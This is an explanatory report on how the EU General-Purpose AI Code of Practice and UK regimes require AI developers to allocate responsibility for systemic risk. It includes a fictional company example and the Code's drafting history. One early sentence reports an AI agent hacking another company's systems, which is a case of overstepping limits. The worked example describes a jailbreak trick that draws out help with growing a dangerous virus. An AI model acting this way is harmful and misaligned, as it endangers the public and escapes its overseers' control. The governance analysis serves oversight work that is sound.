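# Legal requirements for AI developers to assign responsibility for systemic risk to named people

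## What does it mean to assign responsibility for systemic risk?

Some laws and codes require companies that develop the most capable AI models to decide in advance whose job it is to prevent large-scale harm. The most detailed such rule is in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission published in July 2025. The UK has related rules for banks and online platforms, some of which apply to individual managers as well as companies.

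The rules address the problem of diffused responsibility. Suppose a company releases a model and a criminal group uses it to attack a hospital network. The research team built the model, but the product team decided to release it after reading the safety team's test results. The safety team ran the tests it had time for and reported that some were unfinished. The chief executive had approved the schedule, and the board never received the results. Investigators cannot show that any of these people had the job of preventing the attack.

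In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). To learn from such an event, an outsider would need to know who set the agent's permissions, who was watching it and who had the authority to shut it off.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated how responsible different actors are for dealing with various AI risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI were rated highest. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received median ratings of 4 to 5 for most kinds of risk, and the people affected received 2 to 3. The study treated developers as a single kind of actor, so its ratings don't show who within a company is responsible. It defined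 responsibility as an actor's "obligation, capability, and causal influence", which are often divided among different people in a company. For example, a researcher whose work creates a risk may have no authority to delay a release, and the executive who has that authority may have no duty to look into the risk.

### Allocation, designation and personal liability

Lawmakers have tried three kinds of rule, and they often combine them.

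An allocation duty requires a company to divide responsibility for a risk among roles or levels of management. For example, a company that signs the safety part of the Code commits to defining responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation" (as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). It can do this by recording that its head of research manages the risk, without naming that person to a regulator.

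A designation duty requires a company to name a particular person as responsible, usually by telling a regulator who it is. For example, UK banks must tell their regulators which senior manager is responsible for each main area of the business.

A person who is personally liable can be fined, banned, ordered to pay damages or prosecuted, either for the company's breach or for their own part in it. Under the UK Online Safety Act, a manager whom a platform has named to the regulator can be guilty of a crime if the platform fails to answer a demand for information and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this.

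Naming a person does not by itself make that person liable. EU data protection law requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer and give the regulator that officer's contact details, but the company is liable for breaches. UK banking rules, by contrast, require banks to assign responsibilities to named people, who can be held personally liable.

The EU Code requires companies only to allocate responsibility for systemic risk. Commitment 8, which covers this duty, gives job titles such as Head of Research and Chief Risk Officer as examples. It does not require the company to submit anyone's name, and it creates no penalty for the person who holds the job. The phrase "named people" therefore applies only loosely to the EU Code, though it fits the UK regimes well.

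### Systemic risk, providers and the training threshold

The EU rule concerns a small group of companies, identified by the definitions in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can go into many different products. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. The provider is almost always a company, and the legal duties rest on that company even when one executive made the decision that led to harm.

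In its questions and answers on the AI Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. The term has a different meaning in finance, where it refers to one failure bringing down other institutions. Under the Act, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance from a model into the many products that other companies build on it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the Code must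 always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

The definition refers to the most advanced models, so its scope changes as the technology advances, but the numerical test that lawmakers attached to it has not changed. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion elementary calculations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 after that year's amendments, still gives this threshold. A threshold one hundred times lower, 10^23, marks the larger class of general-purpose models whose providers have mainly documentation and copyright duties.

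The threshold creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model's capabilities do not present systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

There is dispute over whether the 10^25 threshold still picks out the right companies. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its requirements. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) reports that about 33 models were already over the threshold in July 2025. One provider can have several such models, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the trend is clear enough. The drafters themselves cited estimates of hundreds of models within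 a few years. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the number without new legislation from Parliament. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although the market expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

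A company with thousands of staff can assign separate responsibilities for systemic risk to a board committee, several executives and an audit department. A young company that has just crossed the threshold may have none of these, so the Code allows smaller firms simpler arrangements.

### How the AI Act, Article 55 and the Code fit together

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out in full. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. Article 55 does not specify who inside the company should do any of this. Legislators kept the Act broad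 so that it would not go out of date, and detailed European technical standards can take years to write, so the Code provides the detail until those standards are ready. Its Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments, and the eighth covers how responsibility is allocated.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55; one that does not sign must still comply and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. CSET described the Code as carrying a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a provider that signs complies with the Act. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) limits this presumption to formal European standards, and the text of Article 55 supports this narrower reading. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the provider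 company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### The three lines model

Commitment 8's division of labour closely resembles the three lines model, which banks and other large companies have used for years. In that model, the people who run a risky activity also manage its risks, a separate group helps and monitors them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, relates the commitment's measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

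For example, a company's next model might be good at finding software flaws. The head of research, whose teams train the model, has to keep it from helping criminals break into computers. That means testing it, adding safeguards and holding back the release if the safeguards fail. A chief risk officer, who has no product to deliver, sets standards for the tests and checks the results.

Suppose the researchers test the model in March, keep training it until May, and release the May version based on the March tests. The head of research should have repeated the tests. The risk officer should have noticed that the released version was not the one tested. The auditors, who examine a sample of past releases, should discover that the risk officer's staff never compare version numbers, and should report this to the board without first clearing it with either executive.

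In the Code's terms, the head of research has risk ownership, the chief risk officer has risk support and monitoring, and the auditors provide risk assurance. The board committee that receives the auditors' report has risk oversight.

The jobs are separate because the head of research benefits from a quick release and is poorly placed to judge whether it is too early. The risk officer can judge that more freely but has an interest in believing that the company's checks work, so someone else audits those checks.

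Separating responsibilities on paper can still fail in practice. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the conduct of banks after the financial crisis, concluded in 2013 that the three lines model had given the banks a false sense of security. Banks had blurred their lines of responsibility, and risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the colleagues who brought in the money. An AI company would have a similar problem if its risk officer could comment on a release but not delay it, or if nobody on its audit team understood model evaluations. Commitment 8 partly addresses this problem because it also covers the resources of the people responsible and the company's wider attitude to risk.

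### Why lawmakers want responsibility assigned

The case for Commitment 8 comes from its content, from neighbouring provisions and from older rules in other industries. None of the ten recitals that introduce the Safety and Security chapter gives a reason for this commitment in particular.

The oldest reason for assigning responsibility to named people is to prevent it from being diffused. The same UK commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Recording beforehand who is responsible for each risk weakens both defences, because the record shows whose job it was to know. The record is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. An executive who sees that they are responsible for a risk can ask for the staff and time to deal with it, and two executives who each thought the other was responsible can find out before the release.

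Another reason to assign responsibility is to get information to a company's leaders. The Code's recital on serious incidents says that the relevant information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. The drafters used this to justify keeping records in advance, but it also supports assigning responsibility. Scattered test results and user complaints will seldom reach a board unless somebody has the task of collecting them and a right to be heard there.

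Regulators also need to know whom to ask. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can request information and interview company staff, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people in July 2026, by Stan's count. Under the Code's transparency chapter, signatories publish contact details through which the AI Office can request documents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These details are of limited help because whoever answers the requests may have had no part in the decision to release a model. If the company has also described how it allocates responsibility, officials know which executive's decisions to examine.

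The last reason is deterrence, since executives have more cause to prevent a failure if they know others can trace it to them. The strength of this incentive depends on the kind of rule. Under an allocation duty such as the EU's, executives risk their reputation and perhaps their job, while the company pays any fine. They may face a ban or a criminal trial if the rule imposes personal liability. That liability can undermine the aim of informing the board, because a manager who fears prosecution has a motive to keep bad news out of writing.

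## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

Commitment 8 binds signatories, the providers that have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code. They commit to deciding who is responsible for managing the systemic risks of their models (Measure 8.1), giving those people adequate resources (Measure 8.2) and promoting a healthy attitude to risk (Measure 8.3). Measure 1.1 also requires them to describe the allocation of responsibility in a document that goes to the AI Office.

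Measure 8.1 opens with a loosely worded general duty. A presumption clause then lists specific arrangements, and a signatory that adopts all of them counts as having fulfilled the Measure. The clause contains the most concrete details in Commitment 8, including the rule that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research. A signatory that does not follow the clause can still comply by fulfilling the general duty another way.

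### The general duty in Measure 8.1

Signatories must "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter lists four:

- Risk oversight: supervising the processes and measures by which the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- Risk ownership: managing the risks themselves, together with those processes and measures, and managing the response to serious incidents.
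- Risk support and monitoring: helping with the processes and measures, and checking on them.
- Risk assurance: telling the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, whether the processes and measures are adequate. This assurance must come from inside the company and, "as appropriate", from outside as well.

Overseers are responsible for the company's processes, and owners for the risks themselves. For example, a board committee that oversees risk has to make sure the company has a sound way to find out whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, but it doesn't have to answer that question itself. The owner has to get the answer, act on it, and take charge if the model later causes harm.

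The four responsibilities are a minimum. The chapter's glossary defines "including", and other forms of the word, as introducing a set that is not exhaustive but that the signatory must cover in full. The Measure introduces the four responsibilities with "includes", so a signatory cannot drop any of them and may need to add others. For example, a company that lets anyone download its model might give one executive the final decision on each release, because it cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

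Signatories must divide the responsibilities among five levels of the organisation. The first two are functions of the management body, the EU's general term for the people who direct a company and the people who supervise them. In its supervisory function, the management body monitors the executives' decisions, though a separate independent council or board can do this instead. In its executive function, it sets strategy and runs the company day to day. One board may perform both functions, or national law may split them between two. The third level is the operational teams whose work is relevant to the risk. The fourth and fifth are internal assurance providers, such as an audit department, and external ones, such as an outside auditing firm.

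The general duty does not match responsibilities to levels, so a signatory has to decide whether, for example, an operational team or an executive will support and monitor the risk owners. It mentions internal and external assurance providers only "if available", so it does not require a company without an audit department to create one, but the company must still find somebody to provide internal assurance.

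### The presumption clause

The presumption clause pairs each responsibility with a particular kind of body or person. It has lighter versions for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-caps (SMCs), companies that have just outgrown the SME category.

| Responsibility | Larger signatories | SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Can rest mainly with one member of the management body in its supervisory function |
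| Risk ownership | Executives who also run the activities that may create systemic risk, such as a Head of Research or Head of Product; they pass lower-level duties to operational managers | No lighter version |
| Risk support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, who does not also run those activities | At least one executive with this task |
| Risk assurance | A suitable party, such as a Head of Internal Audit or a sub-committee, with support from an internal audit function or equivalent and from outside assurance as appropriate | The management body in its supervisory function periodically assesses the company's processes and measures |

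A signatory benefits from the presumption only if it adopts all four arrangements. One that has a board committee, risk owners and a chief risk officer but no assurance has not necessarily breached the Code, but it has to show that it meets the general duty without relying on the presumption.

The rule on ownership makes the people who can change a risk responsible for it. A Head of Research decides which capabilities to train and how long to test, so making another executive the owner would give the duty to someone without the power to fulfil it. The clause also provides for a "cascading responsibility structure", which helps in a large company, where the Head of Research cannot follow every project. The Head of Research might make one manager responsible for risks from work on biology and another for risks from work on software agents, while remaining responsible for both.

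The clause is less clear about who assesses the risks. The general duty has owners manage the assessment processes, but the presumption clause makes the executive assigned support and monitoring responsible for "conducting risk assessments". The two provisions are compatible if the research staff test the model and the risk officer's staff use the results to judge how serious the danger is. A signatory should write down this or a similar division. Otherwise, when a test needs repeating, the research staff may leave it to the risk office, which may believe they have already repeated it.

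The chapter does not define SMEs and SMCs. Under the Commission's general definitions, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and an SMC fewer than 750, and both must also meet a limit on turnover or total assets. A company's size can be a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A developer with 200 staff and little revenue may qualify for the lighter arrangements even if its investors have paid for a very large training run.

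This matters most for support and monitoring, because the lighter version for smaller companies does not repeat the ban on running research or product development. It can be read as relaxing the ban, since larger companies already need at least one executive for support and monitoring, and the sentence on smaller companies would otherwise add almost nothing. One could also argue that the ban applies to every signatory. If the ban is relaxed, the research chief of a 60-person developer could own the risk and also be the only executive who monitors it. The company would then depend heavily on whichever board member had risk oversight.

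The presumption clause covers only Measure 8.1, so a company could adopt all four arrangements and still breach Measure 8.2 by giving its risk officer no staff. The clause is also separate from the AI Act's presumption of conformity, which only formal European standards confer. Even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the Act, according to the Code's objectives, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

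### Resources under Measure 8.2

Signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must be appropriate to the systemic risks of the signatories' models and must include people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

Computing power is on the list because testing an advanced model can take a lot of it. Testers may have to run a model on hundreds of long tasks to find out whether it can break into a computer network, and the same chips could be used to train the next model or serve customers. If the Head of Research controls all the chips, a risk officer with a generous budget may still have to wait until after the release to run the tests.

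Access to information also matters, because an auditor who sees only the research team's summary for the board cannot tell whether the team left out a bad result. People also need access to knowledge, since they may not understand the raw results. An appendix to the chapter requires the teams that evaluate models to combine technical skill with expertise in the risk concerned. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate in a relevant subject and three years of work in the field. It has no equivalent list for risk officers or auditors.

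Measure 8.2 sets no minimum headcount, budget or share of computing power, which makes a breach hard to prove in a borderline case. But it requires the management body to oversee how these resources are allocated, so the AI Office could ask whether the board ever considered the allocation. A company would have trouble showing that it did if its directors had never seen the risk officer's budget.

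### Risk culture under Measure 8.3

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and take appropriate steps to ensure that people with responsibilities for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. It gives seven examples of signs of a healthy culture.

Several of the Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture concern how managers behave. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's risk framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about systemic risk. Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to give an unbiased view and discourage excessive risk-taking. For example, an evaluator whose bonus depends on meeting the release date has a reason to pass a doubtful model.

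In other examples, employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, know how to raise them and understand the framework. They also use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. But if nobody has used a channel for a year, staff may have had nothing to report or may have been afraid to speak up, and an anonymous survey can help to establish which.

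The remaining two protect whistleblowers. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find. It also does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person reasonably believes it is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and subtler penalties such as a bad performance review.

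The Measure offers the seven signs of a healthy culture only as examples, so a signatory can have such a culture without showing all of them. One of the signs is protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, which other law may still require. A recital to the chapter preserves any duties under the EU directive on whistleblowers. The drafters regarded the existing legal protections as limited.

### Describing the allocation in the Framework

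Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework ("the Framework") that sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe how the signatory allocates responsibility for those processes, which allows the AI Office to check the allocation.

A company must notify the Commission when a model reaches the training threshold for systemic risk. It must confirm its Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market. Confirming the Framework means getting whatever approvals the company's own procedures require. Within five business days of confirmation, the company must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy.

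Signatories must also keep the Framework up to date and review it at least every 12 months after the model goes on the market. They must review it sooner if they have reason, such as a serious incident, to think that it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. The review covers whether the Framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it, including any departures since the last review and the reasons for them. Signatories must log what changed in each new version and why. If a company moved its safety team from the risk officer to the Head of Research, officials could see the change and the company's explanation in the log.

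The Code's glossary counts the steps a signatory takes under Commitment 8 as "governance mitigations", alongside technical safeguards such as filters on a model's answers. People assigned oversight or assurance therefore have to consider whether the company has given responsibilities to the right people, as well as whether those people are doing their jobs.

### The Commission's report on interpreting Commitment 8

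The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 came out on 28 October 2026, more than a year after the Code. The EU Publications Office's catalogue lists only the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology as its author. The report covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification.

The report interprets the text by the usual methods of EU law, which look at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers two general principles, proportionality and *effet utile* (French for "useful effect"). Proportionality means that a duty should not be heavier than its aim requires, and *effet utile* means that a provision should be read in a way that gives it some practical effect. The report uses this legal analysis and its comparison with other industries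 to derive implementation priorities for each of the three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

Signatories have reason to take such recommendations seriously, because they accept in the chapter's recitals that its provisions should be read in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. A report published by the Commission may not count as such guidance, but a company whose arrangements differ from the checklist would be wise to record why.

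### Roles, names and publication

The Code requires roles rather than names, so a Framework that assigned responsibility for a risk to "the Head of Research" would be specific enough. If someone new took over that role, the Framework would still be accurate and the company would have nothing to report, whereas a UK bank would have to tell its regulator about the new postholder.

To rely on the presumption clause, a company must assign some responsibilities to individuals. At least one executive must be responsible for support and monitoring, so assigning that job to "the safety team" as a whole is not enough. A committee can be responsible for oversight. The wording on assurance is inconsistent because it allows a sub-committee to hold the responsibility but then refers to the holder as "this individual".

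Under Measure 10.2, signatories have to publish a summary of their Framework only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary if each of their models is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The AI Office may therefore know which executive is responsible for a risk while the public, including journalists and injured people, knows only that the company has a governance process.

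### How much discretion the wording leaves

The glossary does not define "clearly". Signatories accept in a recital that they should interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which suggests a practical test. An allocation is clear if each person involved could tell from it what they have to do, and no two of them could each reasonably think the job was the other's. For example, "Leadership is responsible for safety" would fail this test in any company with more than one leader.

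Signatories must assign every responsibility, but "as suitable" lets them divide responsibilities among the five levels in a way that fits their governance and complexity. A firm with two layers of management, for example, does not have to add a third.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" more strictly than everyday usage does, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice or something more advanced. Best practice means whatever providers of these models accept as the best approach at the time. Schuett, who applied the three lines model to AI companies in the journal *AI & Society*, described the model as best practice in industries such as finance and aviation. That is not quite enough under the Code's definition, because AI developers themselves must accept it as best practice. The definition also makes the standard partly circular,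 since a weak approach could count as best practice if no developer had accepted a better one.

The word "appropriate" causes most difficulty at the start of the presumption clause, which applies where signatories adopt the four arrangements "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". A company could argue that a part-time auditor is enough because its model is only slightly dangerous, and the Code's recital on proportionality gives this some support. But the AI Office could use the same words to argue that a company with a very dangerous model needs more than two auditors to check the work of a thousand researchers. So a company that has filled every post in the clause still cannot be certain that the presumption applies to it.

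### Holding two responsibilities

The general duty does not forbid one person from holding two responsibilities. At larger companies, however, the presumption clause bars the executive responsible for support and monitoring from also running research, product development or another core activity that may produce systemic risk. Risk owners are by definition the executives who run those activities, so they cannot also be the independent monitor. The same applies to a chief executive, at least one who is directly responsible for research and products.

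The ban does not cover reporting lines. A chief risk officer could report to the Head of Product, who would set the officer's pay and could block a promotion. The company would still satisfy the wording as long as the officer counted as a member of the management body and ran no product work. A better argument against this arrangement comes from Measure 8.3, which lists sufficient independence for risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture.

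The Code also doesn't expressly forbid combining monitoring with assurance. A chief risk officer who did both would be evaluating their own checks and reporting the result to the board. The purpose of assurance weighs against this, and so does *effet utile* (the principle that provisions should be read so that they have practical effect), since the two responsibilities would then hardly differ. A small company may have little choice but to combine them, which is presumably why the lighter version of the clause gives the periodic assessment to the supervisory body.

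Existing job titles do not always fit these categories. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant decisions to train or release models and oversees the company's safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear whether this officer is a decision-maker in the first line or an independent check in the second.

### Alternatives to the presumption clause

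A signatory that prefers a different structure can rely on the general duty. Suppose a company keeps its safety team inside the research department so that safety staff learn about problems sooner. It has no chief risk officer, but the head of the safety team can veto any release, and only an independent safety council can overrule the veto. An outside firm audits the tests twice a year and reports to the council. The company does not meet the presumption clause, because no executive outside research monitors the risk. It still covers all four responsibilities, and its monitor has more power over a release than the clause requires.

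The company would have to defend this choice. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and their reasons for choosing any practice they rely on to comply, and they provide this information to the AI Office on request. A recital on innovation recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. This is difficult to prove for a governance structure, because a company cannot compare two boards under identical conditions the way it can test two filters on the same set of dangerous requests. Many signatories will probably find it easier to adopt the clause than to argue that an alternative is equivalent.

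### A worked example

Larkfield is a fictional developer with 800 staff, too many to qualify for the lighter arrangements. About 450 people work in research and engineering, 200 in product and sales, 30 on safety and the rest in administration. Its board is made up of the chief executive and six outside directors. The head of the safety team reports to the Head of Research.

Larkfield's first Framework says: "Safety is a shared responsibility. Senior leadership reviews significant risks with support from the safety team, and the board receives regular updates." This mentions three levels of the organisation but barely defines their responsibilities. The board receives updates, which is not the same as overseeing risk, and no committee has the job of asking questions. "Senior leadership" could mean any of five executives. The safety team provides support, but its head reports to the person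 whose work the team is supposed to monitor, and nobody provides assurance.

One Saturday, an outside researcher reports that a simple trick makes Larkfield's model give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. The head of safety confirms the problem by noon but has no authority to restrict the model. The Head of Product has that authority but thinks the research department should handle the flaw because it arose in training. The Head of Research thinks the product department is responsible for anything already on sale. The chief executive is on a long flight, and the model stays available until Monday.

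Larkfield then rewrites its allocation to meet the presumption clause.

The board sets up a risk committee of three outside directors. The committee meets every two months and before each major release. It reviews how Larkfield tests its models and what happened when earlier tests missed something.

The Head of Research owns a model's risks until release and makes individual managers responsible for biology, cyber capabilities and loss of control. The Head of Product owns the risks after release, handles the response to incidents, and has written authority to restrict or withdraw a model at any hour. A deputy has the same authority when the Head of Product is away. The clause does not require this particular division, but without some division Larkfield's two owners could have the same argument they had that Saturday.

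A new Chief Risk Officer takes over risk support and monitoring, joins the executive management and reports to the chief executive. The safety team moves under this officer, who has no responsibility for research or products. The research department still tests its own models, while the officer's staff choose some tests to repeat and write the risk assessment for each release.

For risk assurance, Larkfield appoints a Head of Internal Audit with three staff, one of whom has worked as a model evaluator. An outside firm helps with an audit each year. The Head of Internal Audit reports to the risk committee, and no executive can edit the report before the committee receives it.

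Larkfield also has to meet the other two measures. The risk committee reviews the Chief Risk Officer's budget and staffing twice a year. It also reserves a fixed share of Larkfield's chips for safety tests so that the Head of Research cannot reclaim them before a deadline. Bonuses for risk staff no longer depend on release dates. Larkfield surveys all its employees anonymously every year and gives the results to the committee.

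If the same report arrived now, the Head of Product or the deputy would restrict the model that afternoon. The Chief Risk Officer's staff would look for other versions of the trick. The auditors would later examine why the pre-release tests missed it and report to the risk committee.

If Larkfield had 300 staff and qualified as an SMC, it could assign these responsibilities to fewer people. One outside director could oversee systemic risk instead of a committee, and one executive would support and monitor the risk owners. The board could approve the annual review of the Framework instead of relying on an audit department. The Heads of Research and Product would still own the risks.

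Suppose the Chief Risk Officer of the larger Larkfield resigns and the Head of Research covers the job for three months. The company no longer meets the presumption clause, because the same executive now creates the risk and monitors it. Its Framework is also out of date, since it describes two separate roles. The chief financial officer could fill in without breaking the ban, but Larkfield would have to make sure they had staff who could explain the test results, because Measure 8.2 covers knowledge as well as money.

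## How was the EU wording drafted?

In the first version of Commitment 8, from November 2024, the drafters asked companies in three sentences to give their executives and board responsibility for systemic risk. A month later they proposed a chief risk officer and an internal audit department. Some of those consulted found this too prescriptive, so the drafters moved the detail into a presumption clause that companies could choose not to follow. They revised that clause before the final text appeared in July 2025.

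### Drafters and timetable

The AI Office chose thirteen outside experts to lead the drafting, partly for their independence, including from financial interests. They divided the work among four groups, and the fourth, on governance, covered the allocation of responsibility. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group. The vice-chairs were Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The leaders of all four groups presented each draft together, so outsiders cannot tell who wrote a particular line.

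The code went through three drafts on a tight timetable. The European Commission published its *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. Participants had two weeks to comment. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December, with comments due by 15 January. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March, about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. By then the drafters had received 354 replies to their survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, and had held workshops for providers. The Commission's final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), missed its May deadline by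 more than two months.

The table compares the four versions. In the last two columns, the rows for the board, executives and assurance describe the presumption clause, which is optional.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Measure 15 | Commitment 14 | Commitment II.10 | Commitment 8 |
| Board | Responsibility and resources for oversight, for example through a risk committee | Specific members oversee risk and can see at least everything the company records for the authorities | A specific committee | A specific committee, or one or more independent bodies |
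| Executives | Responsibility and resources for addressing systemic risk | A chief risk officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed risk department | Heads of research or product own the risk; an executive outside those areas monitors it | As in March, with "at least one" monitoring executive |
| Assurance | Not covered | Internal audit that reports directly to the board members overseeing risk | Internal audit that is independent of the executives and follows industry best practice | Internal audit or an equivalent, with "appropriate" activities |
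| Roles given as examples | None | Chief Risk Officer | Adds Head of Research, Head of Product, Chief Audit Executive and Head of Internal Audit | Adds Vice President, Safety & Security Framework |
| Smaller companies | Left as an open question | Lighter versions for SMEs | Lighter versions for SMEs | Lighter versions for SMEs and SMCs |
| Presumption clause | No | No | Yes, with two ways to qualify | Yes, with one way to qualify |
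| Whistleblower protection | Separate measure | Separate commitment | Separate commitment | Two examples of a healthy risk culture |

### The Seoul commitments and the first draft

The companies that Measure 15 would cover were already familiar with the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

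The AI Act required the drafters to take international approaches into account, and they cited the Seoul commitments elsewhere in the Code, on involving outsiders in release decisions. Measure 15 cites only the Act, but its wording is close to the Seoul text, which also pairs responsibility with resources. The drafters specified the levels of the company that must have both, which the Seoul text had left open. The final Code keeps the pairing in Measures 8.1 and 8.2.

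When the drafters published Measure 15, they asked whether the requirements should vary with the provider's size and whether to give more or different examples of how to comply.

### The chief risk officer

The second draft split responsibility among the people whose work creates the risk, those who manage or oversee it, and those who give independent assurance. Its "potential" key performance indicators described what compliance might look like. In a larger company, a chief risk officer would support and oversee risk management. In an SME, a specific member of the executive team would be responsible for it, with enough staff and time to do the job.

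These indicators referred to the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. Schuett had explained in an *AI & Society* article how AI companies could adopt that model. He and Anderljung both worked at GovAI. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued that these companies needed auditors who were organisationally independent of senior management and reported directly to the board. The second draft included the direct reporting line, and the third added organisational independence in almost the same words. Neither version of the provision cites Schuett, so his influence is an inference from the similar wording and the shared workplace. The drafters could have taken both ideas from the Institute's publications.

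The drafters said they made several of the changes in response to feedback on the first draft. Stakeholders had asked for language that suited different kinds of organisation and suggested stronger oversight through internal audit and a healthy risk culture. The drafters adopted the EU term "management body" to accommodate companies without a separate board and executive team.

They did not record who had made each request about the responsibility provision, and referred only to "stakeholders". On a neighbouring provision, about outside testing of models, they distinguished between providers, who resisted a strict mandate, and other stakeholders, who wanted mandatory testing before release. The responsibility provision may not have been a priority for everyone who replied. For example, CDT Europe, a civil-society organisation in Brussels, opened its comments on the first draft with the list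 of systemic risks, which it thought gave too little weight to discrimination and privacy.

### The presumption clause

Some stakeholders told the drafters that the December version was too prescriptive. In the third draft, the drafters replied that this was partly a misunderstanding, because some readers had thought the indicators were compulsory. That mistake was easy to make because Commitment 14 had no measures beneath it, so the indicators were its only concrete content. One indicator was that the signatory "has appointed a Chief Risk Officer (or equivalent)".

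Stakeholders also commonly asked which existing standards they could use to show compliance. The drafters addressed both points by dropping performance indicators from the whole Code and writing the first presumption clause. A company could qualify by adopting a full set of roles, much like those in the final text, or by following any one of four existing documents. These were the international risk management standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000, the Three Lines Model, and Govern 2, a part of the US government's AI Risk Management Framework.

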